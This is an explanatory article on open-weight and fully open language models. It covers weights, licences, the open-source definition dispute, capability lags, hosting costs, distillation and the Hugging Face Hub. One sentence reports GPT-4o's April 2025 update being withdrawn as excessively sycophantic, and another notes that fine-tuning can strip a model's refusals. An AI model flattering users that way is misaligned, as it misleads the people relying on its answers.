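# Open-weight and open-source language models: Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the safety trade-offs of openness

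## What an open language model is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An open language model is one that people other than its developer can download, run on their own machines and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open models. Many of the best-known commercial models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT, are closed, or proprietary. They stay on their developers' servers, and the public uses them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

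Developers of open language models differ in how much they publish. Most open releases are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs, though the developer may withhold everything else. Far fewer are fully open models, which also come with their training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, makes its Olmo models fully open. Developers share both kinds of model on the Hub, the website of the company Hugging Face.

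A language model is a set of files, and both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models come from this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these models allow more open research and testing, but that people can also modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

### Weights, and the training that sets them

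A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and the weights (or parameters), which are the numbers those operations use. Nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads source code. When a user types a question, the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. It passes these through many layers of weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Then it picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card (the documentation that accompanies a release), *Kimi K3*.

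The weights begin as random values. In pretraining, the long first stage, a training program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and skills. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove later. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, a set of usually shorter stages, teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests.

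Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Because it works by adjusting the weights, anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do it, for example to teach a model the vocabulary of contract law or to stop it from refusing requests. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer must send the developer the data, and the developer decides what to allow.

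### Running a model and calling an API

A person who calls a closed model's API sends text to servers that the developer controls, where the model runs, and gets back only the answer. Since every request passes through those servers, the developer can charge for it, record it, block it or close the account. It can also replace the model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an April update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year. They put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing those copies.

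To run a model locally, a user downloads the weights and loads them with inference software, which carries out the model's arithmetic. For example, the Hub page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* gives one command to install vLLM, an inference program, and another to start a server that runs the model. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a company can point existing applications at it with little rewriting. If the company runs the server on its own machines, prompts and answers need never leave them.

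The obstacle is size. Moonshot stores each of the 2.8 trillion weights in four bits, or half a byte, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. The whole download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. Only 104 billion weights are used to produce any one token, which saves computation, but the machine must still store the rest, and no ordinary laptop can. Many users therefore pay another company to host the model. Willison counted seven such providers on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their customers are calling an API again, and the host can see their prompts, but they can change hosts or move the model in-house and keep the same weights.

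### The parts of a release

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the contents of a release into the model itself, material for analysing its risks and material for replicating it. The groups overlap. Training data, for instance, serves risk analysis, but nobody can replicate the same model without it. A complete release would contain the following:

- The weights, with which a recipient can run the model, fine-tune it and inspect its internal computations (white-box access).
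- Inference code, without which the weights do nothing.
- Training code, including settings such as the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). It shows how the developer built the model and lets others repeat the procedure on data of their own.
- Training data, which a recipient can search to learn what the model read, or filter and use to train a new model.
- Checkpoints, which show when in training an ability or a fault appeared, and from which others can branch off with different data.
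- Training logs, which record measurements such as prediction error over the course of a run and help other teams to diagnose their own.
- Evaluations, meaning the model's scores on tests. With the weights in hand, outsiders can rerun the tests for themselves.
- A licence, which sets out what the recipient may do with everything else.

In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) lists Kimi among the open-weight families. He lists Olmo 3, a reasoning model Ai2 released in November 2025, among the releases with weights, data and code. Lambert helped build the Olmo family. The table compares Kimi and Olmo 3 with a typical closed model.

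| Part | Closed model (such as Claude) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Inference code | Withheld | Published; runs in vLLM and similar programs | Published |
| Training code | Withheld | None on the model card | Published |
| Training data | Withheld | None on the model card | Published |
| Checkpoints | Withheld | Final weights only | Published |
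| Evaluations | Scores the developer chooses to publish | Scores on more than 40 benchmarks | Published scores |
| Terms | Terms of service | Custom licence with a revenue gate | Open-source terms |

Some releases fall between the last two columns. Lambert's example is the chip maker NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which comes with much but not all of its training data.

### The dispute over "open source"

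When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it described the model as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, objected. Its response, *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

The software definition did not settle what an open-source model would be, because it requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and a trained model has no obvious equivalent. After a long consultation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete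 code for training and running the system, and "data information".

That last requirement was the most contentious because it does not oblige developers to release all their training data. They must describe all of it, including its origin, selection, labelling and filtering, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes of data. Developers must share data that they can legally share, state where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that they cannot share, such as medical records. OSI's reason is mainly legal, since many laws permit training on material but not redistributing it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who consent to their records being used for AI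 but not published. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, Olmo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

Some critics consider the rule too weak. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, a post for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Bradley M. Kühn (2024) argued that the public cannot reproduce the process that made a system unless its training sets are published. Kühn blamed OSI's decision to write a definition that some existing systems could meet. FOSS Force reported that Bruce Perens, the main author of the original software definition, proposed a shorter rule that treats training data as the model's source code and holds it to the same standard. The Free Software Foundation reached a similar preliminary view. One reason, given in Kooyman's slides for the foundation, is that users should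 be able to retrain a model from scratch and not only add to its training. OSI replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

Much of this disagreement depends on which freedom is at stake. OSI has a good case on the freedom to modify a model. Practitioners mostly fine-tune existing weights, and OSI's volunteers judged training and data-processing code more important for modification than the data. The critics' case is stronger on the freedom to study a model. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. They relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, and OSI's definition does not always require either. Kühn did not claim to know where to draw the line and expected a reasonable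 answer to take at least a decade.

Other critics find the definition too strict. *What is Open Source AI* (2025), a slide deck by Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, recorded their argument that developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code, and that none of the top commercial releases qualifies. The second point still held when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information OSI asks for. Meta rejected the definition, telling reporters that no single definition of open-source AI exists. OSI cannot force companies to follow its definition, as Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) pointed out, and they remain free to use the label as they like. Maffulli's slides proposed fixing the major issues by the end of 2026. In November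 of that year, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

OSI treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not. Solaiman had earlier described release as a gradient with six levels. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, such as DeepMind's Gopher when it was announced. The next level is staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it studied the risks. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or app, such as ChatGPT, and API access, as with the original GPT-3, allows more systematic research. Downloadable models include the weights but not every other part, while fully open systems, such as BLOOM, include everything. Greater openness makes auditing and outside research easier but misuse harder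 to control. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a schedule, not a level of access. The gradient can place Kimi K3 and Nemotron, which a threshold only excludes, but lawmakers who want to exempt open-source AI from some duties still need a threshold.

### Licences

A permissive licence allows anyone to use, modify, sell and redistribute the files, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Lambert's current examples are the MIT licence, which covers DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and Apache 2.0, which covers Alibaba's Qwen, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Both were written for software. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, from 2025, offers similar terms for weights, data and code together. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source in OSI's sense. OpenAI released gpt-oss under one but has not published the model's training data.

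Lambert sorts the conditions that custom licences add into three types. Revenue gates require large businesses to make a separate agreement. Moonshot's applies to companies that sell access to language models and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. MiniMax M3 has a gate at $20 million a year, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Branding duties require users to display a name, such as "Built with Llama". Use restrictions forbid certain applications through an acceptable-use policy, as with Llama, Meta's newer Muse and MiniMax M3. The terms for Gemma 1 to 3 also let Google restrict use remotely.

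Such terms can be selective. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence exempts purely internal use from both the revenue threshold and the branding requirement, and the threshold does not apply to products that only embed the model in particular features. The threshold is aimed at rival hosts, and the newsletter Interconnected observed that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds $20 million in revenue. The previous model, Kimi K2, had a lightly modified MIT licence with only a branding clause. Zhipu also switched from the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to custom terms for GLM-5.3, while Google moved in the opposite direction with Gemma 4.

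It is unclear how far these conditions bind anyone. Lambert notes that many of them are untested in court and that the branding requirements have mostly had little lasting effect. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on this. If copyright does not protect them, a developer would have to rely on contract or some other legal basis to enforce its terms.

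### From BLOOM to Kimi K3

In May 2022 Meta released the weights of OPT with a logbook of its training, and in July the BigScience collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM. Meta's LLaMA appeared in February 2023. Two months later the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of fully open models of different sizes for studying training. Llama 2 and the French company Mistral's first models came out later that year, and Ai2's first Olmo in February 2024. Chinese developers then became prominent. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were out by July 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, and Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November. The 2026 entries in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models are all Chinese: GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

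## How open models compare with proprietary ones in ability, cost and control

On broad tests, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best publicly available closed models did three to five months earlier. The lag is longer on some harder tests. Open models usually cost less per token, but the largest need hardware that few organisations own, so most users of those models pay a hosting company to run them.

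### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap in ability as a lag, the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, and the lag does not predict when an open model will reach that score.

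*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest calculation, dated 3 December 2026, using a related index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

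The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimated that open models had lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the change as a slight widening. The scores are too uncertain for a one-month change to mean much. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

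The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, puts open models four to eight months behind proprietary ones, based on models released up to October 2025. The four-month figure comes from an older version of the Intelligence Index. The eight-month figure, which the institute calls an upper bound, comes from the non-profit METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. The institute suggests that the figures may differ because developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily to mainstream benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

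Mozilla later refitted METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. On that fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the leading open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the closed leader can manage twelve hours of work, the open leader can manage about seven.

Open-weight models can lag further behind in individual fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in cyber capabilities.

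It is less clear whether open models are catching up. In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of an inference company, drew a line through the shrinking lags on the Intelligence Index and extended it to zero. This produced the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), but Dborin did not trust the forecast. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for 3 December 2026, the day the line predicted the lag would reach zero.

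*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time they had needed in the previous era. Closed developers kept improving their models in the meantime, so the lag between open models and the best closed ones may have stayed the same.

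### What distorts the lag

The calculation uses public release dates, but as Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests a model internally for four months before selling it, the published lag excludes those months. Open developers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot AI announced K3 in mid-July in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, offered it immediately through an API and promised the weights by 27 July. Public dates are the right ones for a customer choosing between products, but they are a poor guide to how far one laboratory's research trails another's.

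Tuning for benchmarks can make the lag look too short. A developer who trains a model on published test questions, or many similar ones, can raise its score without improving its other work as much. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in its index to prevent this. Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, draws 60% of the score from tests with private questions or held-out answers. The best open model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, though Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

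Tuning may not explain all of the nine extra points, because Artificial Analysis also changed what it tested. It added scientific research tasks, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best closed model 63%. That gap may reflect a real weakness in science on K3.1 Pro's part. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro came first among all models with 67%.

Other comparisons are just as uneven. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A business may therefore find no gap when building web pages but a large one when searching long case files.

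### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model equals its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each, so it needs 1.4 terabytes. At the same half a byte each, 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes.

Developers often train in 16 bits, or two bytes per parameter, which would make both figures four times as large. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but can make the model less accurate. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4 because Moonshot keeps some weights at higher precision.

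A running model also needs working memory, mainly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, using round parameter counts.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
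| A 32-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | A 24 GB graphics card in a desktop computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Amazon Ergo | About 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A server with eight of the largest chips, or several servers |

The memory fit in the last row is tight. A server with eight 192-gigabyte graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most models, has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the size of the K3 download. A user's post on the Hub, *Serve Kimi-K3 on your own GPUs*, warns that the weights barely fit on a top-end server and leave no room for the cache that a million-token text requires. Eight of the newer 288-gigabyte chips provide about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves some room for the cache.

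People with less hardware are limited to less capable models. Mozilla found that on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year or less. A hobbyist can therefore run something like the previous year's best model at home, and a company with one good server can run a better one. Running Kimi K3 takes the hardware of a cloud provider or large organisation.

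### Renting and self-hosting

Most users of the largest open models rent them because a host can share the hardware among many customers. A company that ran K3 itself for a few hundred requests a day would leave the memory that holds the model idle most of the time. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

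By a rough calculation, buying the hardware to run K3 would cost the same as renting if it produced about 30 to 49 million output tokens a day for three years. In a Hub discussion titled *System requirements?*, one user estimated that K3 needs at least 35 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, at a total cost of $875,000 to $1.4 million. Those chips would hold 2.8 terabytes, or one byte per parameter. The four-bit download would fit on 20 chips, which would cost $500,000 to $800,000 at the same unit prices. That money would buy 33 to 53 billion output tokens at the hosted price of $15 per million. The calculation leaves out the charge for input tokens, which would favour buying, as well as electricity, networking, staff and extra chips for the cache, which would favour renting.

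Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, similarly concludes that self-hosting K3 is worth the cost only at sustained high volume. It recommends that most teams use an API for work that needs a model of K3's class and self-host smaller open models for frequent tasks that need quick answers.

Open models also tend to be cheaper than closed ones when both are rented. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index at 60% of its list price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of that model's price. But in August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price rise that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Because the weights are public, rival hosts can charge less if their own costs allow.

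List prices can mislead because some models produce far more tokens than others to finish the same job, so Artificial Analysis also calculates the cost per task. Its October results show large differences among closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points lower and cost $1.27. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 and scored 35, which was still higher than any open-weight model at the time. A buyer who compares an open model only with the most expensive closed one will overestimate how much money the open model saves.

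### What users gain and lose in control

Self-hosting gives an organisation the most control over its data. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to anyone. Closed vendors have narrowed this advantage for many customers. According to Mozilla, they include security certification, compliance with US health-privacy law and agreements not to retain data in their service. A hospital that uses a closed vendor must trust it to keep its promises, but does not have to run a data centre.

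Users can customise open-weight models more than proprietary ones. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it on any data, quantise it to fit a smaller machine or combine it with other models, without needing permission from the developer beyond the licence. Fine-tuning is most practical with smaller models, because it takes considerably more memory than running a model.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. This matters to a company that has tested a model for a regulated task, and to a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment. People who rent access to an open model can keep using a version after its developer has moved on, as long as some host still offers it, but hosts may quantise the same weights differently or run them with faulty software. Moonshot publishes a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking hosts.

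Organisations and developers that host open models themselves take on work that the vendor of a closed model would do for them. They must buy or rent hardware, install updates, secure the servers and find people who can fix faults at night. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

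More of the developers in Mozilla's survey used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But open models made it into live products 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames poor tooling. Answers from developers who had given up on open models support this, since they complained more than current users did about operational problems, but not about cost or compliance. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has a reason to blame a fixable problem, but it also had a reason to omit the gap and reported it anyway.

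### Who releases weights, and why

Among open-weight models, Chinese developers lead in both ability and use. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese model is about three months ahead of the best American one. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models by token volume on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. That month DeepSeek ended Google's 51-week run as the developer with the most requests. Open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market than of OpenRouter, because many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy from them directly.

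Meta was once the leading American supplier of open-weight models. It released weights from the first LLaMA in 2023 through the Llama 4 generation, and Llama 3.1 had one of the shortest lags in Raschka's comparison. But Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data, which give it an ECI score of 155, about a point below GPT-5.4. In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, whose licence Lambert lists among those with a revenue threshold.

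OpenAI has been more cautious, releasing the weights of a useful model while keeping its best one closed. It released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on the ECI, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.

Amazon unexpectedly released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model at the time, on 1 December 2026, after closing its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July. Ergo scored about 38 on the Intelligence Index (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*) and was 175 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's scale. NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super, the latest in its family of open models, on the same day.

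NVIDIA and Amazon have a commercial motive, which economists call commoditising a complement. A complement is something customers buy along with a company's main product, and when it becomes cheaper, demand for the main product rises. NVIDIA sells chips, and Amazon rents out servers, some with chips it designed. If good models are free, customers have more money and more reason to buy computing power. Lambert adds that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model they can control and that they worry about long-term dependence on China.

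This reasoning does not apply to Moonshot, which has no chips or cloud services to sell. It earns money from its own API and subscriptions, and free weights help rivals compete with both. One solution is a licence that requires large hosts to negotiate separate terms. Ergo also has a revenue-sharing licence, and Lambert considers it crucial whether such licences bring in enough money, because this may decide whether companies keep releasing strong models.

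Open releases can also weaken a competitor. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that models will become a commodity if open ones remain good enough at a fraction of the price, which would be disastrous for the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind has far less to lose from this than the leaders do. People also support open models for non-commercial reasons, which Lambert says include scientific progress, personal freedom and the wish to keep control of AI out of a few hands.

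### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. The developer needs only API access to the teacher, not its weights. Good answers to hard questions are expensive to get from human experts, but a strong teacher supplies them for the price of the tokens.

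Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model, which the main closed vendors' terms of service forbid. Anthropic published the post "Distillation defenses" in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November with "Combatting adversarial distillation".

If open developers owe most of their progress to distillation, the narrow gap is weaker evidence of their own research ability, and closed developers could widen it by guarding their models' outputs. Cloutier and colleagues consider distillation one reason no advance stays secret for long. They also describe competitors working out what a leading laboratory did and repeating it in their own models, which takes engineers and computing power but can be done without copying the laboratory's model outputs.

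Some of Moonshot's progress clearly came from sources other than distillation. Moonshot says that changes to K3's architecture and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability. A teacher model's answers could be part of a data recipe, but they cannot supply a new architecture. K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also hard to explain by imitation alone, since no closed model on the list did as well. The result does not rule out distillation, though, because a developer can distil first and then improve the student model with further training.

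The lag alone does not show how much open models depend on distillation. Distillation would keep them a few months behind, because a student model can learn only from a teacher that is already available, but independent work would also lag if researchers started later or had fewer chips. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do this for Kimi K3 because Moonshot has not published its training data. The new defences at Anthropic and OpenAI may provide indirect evidence. If they work and distillation matters as much as its critics believe, the lag should lengthen over the next few releases.

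## How Hugging Face distributes models, and where the Hub is vulnerable

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the main public library of open-weight models. Anyone can upload a model there and convert or combine other people's models. The Hub held nearly three million models by August 2026. Its users often cannot tell who made a file, what its licence allows or whether it is safe to open.

### The company and its own models

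Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers. The company changed direction after other developers began using its code for running BERT, a language model from Google. That code grew into transformers, a free software library for loading and running models. The Hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute BERT and GPT-2.

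Public repositories are free. Hugging Face earns money from subscriptions that add private storage and security controls, from renting out computing power and from technical support. It is a private company and does not publish financial accounts. In 2023 it raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion from investors including Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, which also publish models on the Hub. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that it had 13 million users and that over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts.

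Hugging Face has also helped to build models. It coordinated BigScience, which used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face then started BigCode with the software company ServiceNow, and BigCode released the programming model StarCoder in 2023. BigCode trained the model on openly licensed source code and let programmers withdraw their work from the dataset.

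The company's later SmolLM models are small enough to run on a laptop or phone. SmolLM3, released in July 2025, has 3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as BLOOM, but Hugging Face trained it on roughly thirty times as much text. Some of that text came from the company's FineWeb datasets. Hugging Face published the data mixture and training settings along with the weights.

### From upload to download

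IBM distributes Granite 3.1, a language model from December 2024, through the Hub in the typical way. It uploaded the files to a repository, a folder that keeps every earlier version. Each change has its own identifier, so a user can request one exact version and get the same files a year later, as long as the repository still exists.

The repository's front page is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 as short reports on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. On the Hub, a card begins with machine-readable labels, such as the model's licence (Apache 2.0 for Granite), its languages and the "base model" it was built from. The uploader fills in these labels, and the Hub's search filters rely on them.

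Publishers can add an access gate to a model. IBM did not add one, but Meta requires people to log in, accept the licence and share contact details before they can download its Llama models. A publisher can approve requests one by one or let the Hub approve them automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that gated models account for just over 3.6% of downloads. With a gate, the publisher can see who requested the files but cannot stop someone who has them from posting a copy elsewhere.

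To download Granite, a programmer gives the transformers library the repository's name. The library fetches a small configuration file, builds the architecture it describes, then downloads the weights and loads them into the model. It keeps a copy on the programmer's disk, so the model can run later without a connection to the Hub. Some repositories include custom code for an unusual architecture, and transformers runs that code only if the programmer explicitly allows it.

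### Descendants

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses base-model labels to reconstruct the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which by 2025 had 146 descendants across five generations. Five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantised ones descended directly from Granite 3.1. The other 128 models all descended from two of the fine-tuned versions.

Many people publish an adapter, a small file of changes to the original weights, instead of a complete fine-tuned model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table of weights W unchanged and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many.

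Merging combines models that share an architecture. The simplest method averages their corresponding weights. Merging requires no training, so a hobbyist can do it cheaply.

Alibaba's Qwen has the most derivatives. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Most derivatives come from outside the original developer. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the same report, the Hub has 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular on home computers, and Qwen's own team published only 54 of them.

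These conversions are very popular. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models received more than 22% of the downloads of models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. Someone who runs a well-known model at home may therefore be trusting the volunteer who converted it as well as the original developer.

### How many models, and whose

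theCUBE Research reports that the number of public models on the Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. Datasets increased from 711,000 to one million, and Spaces, the Hub's demonstration apps, from one million to 1.44 million. About 1.5% of model repositories, some 44,000, received 99.2% of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues produced the most detailed study of the Hub, analysing weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face, where four of the nine authors work, gave the team access to internal records, and the team published its dataset. To reduce the effect of automated traffic, they counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Annotators then recorded details such as licences and training data for the 200 most downloaded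 models in each week, 2,875 models in all.

Those 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. In its March report, Hugging Face attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, probably because it misread the weekly lists as a single list.

The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares would score 0.25, and a monopoly would score 1. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as hobbyists adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion. Companies' share of downloads dropped from 69% to 37%, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

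China overtook the United States in downloads of new models, but its share depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. The table compares the study's figures for models uploaded from August 2024 to August 2025 with those in *China wins the open model race*, The Decoder's news report about the same project.

| Source of the models | Share in the study | Share in the news report |
|---|---|---|
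| China | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| United States | 15.8% | 27.9% |
| Unaffiliated users | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% | 7.2% |

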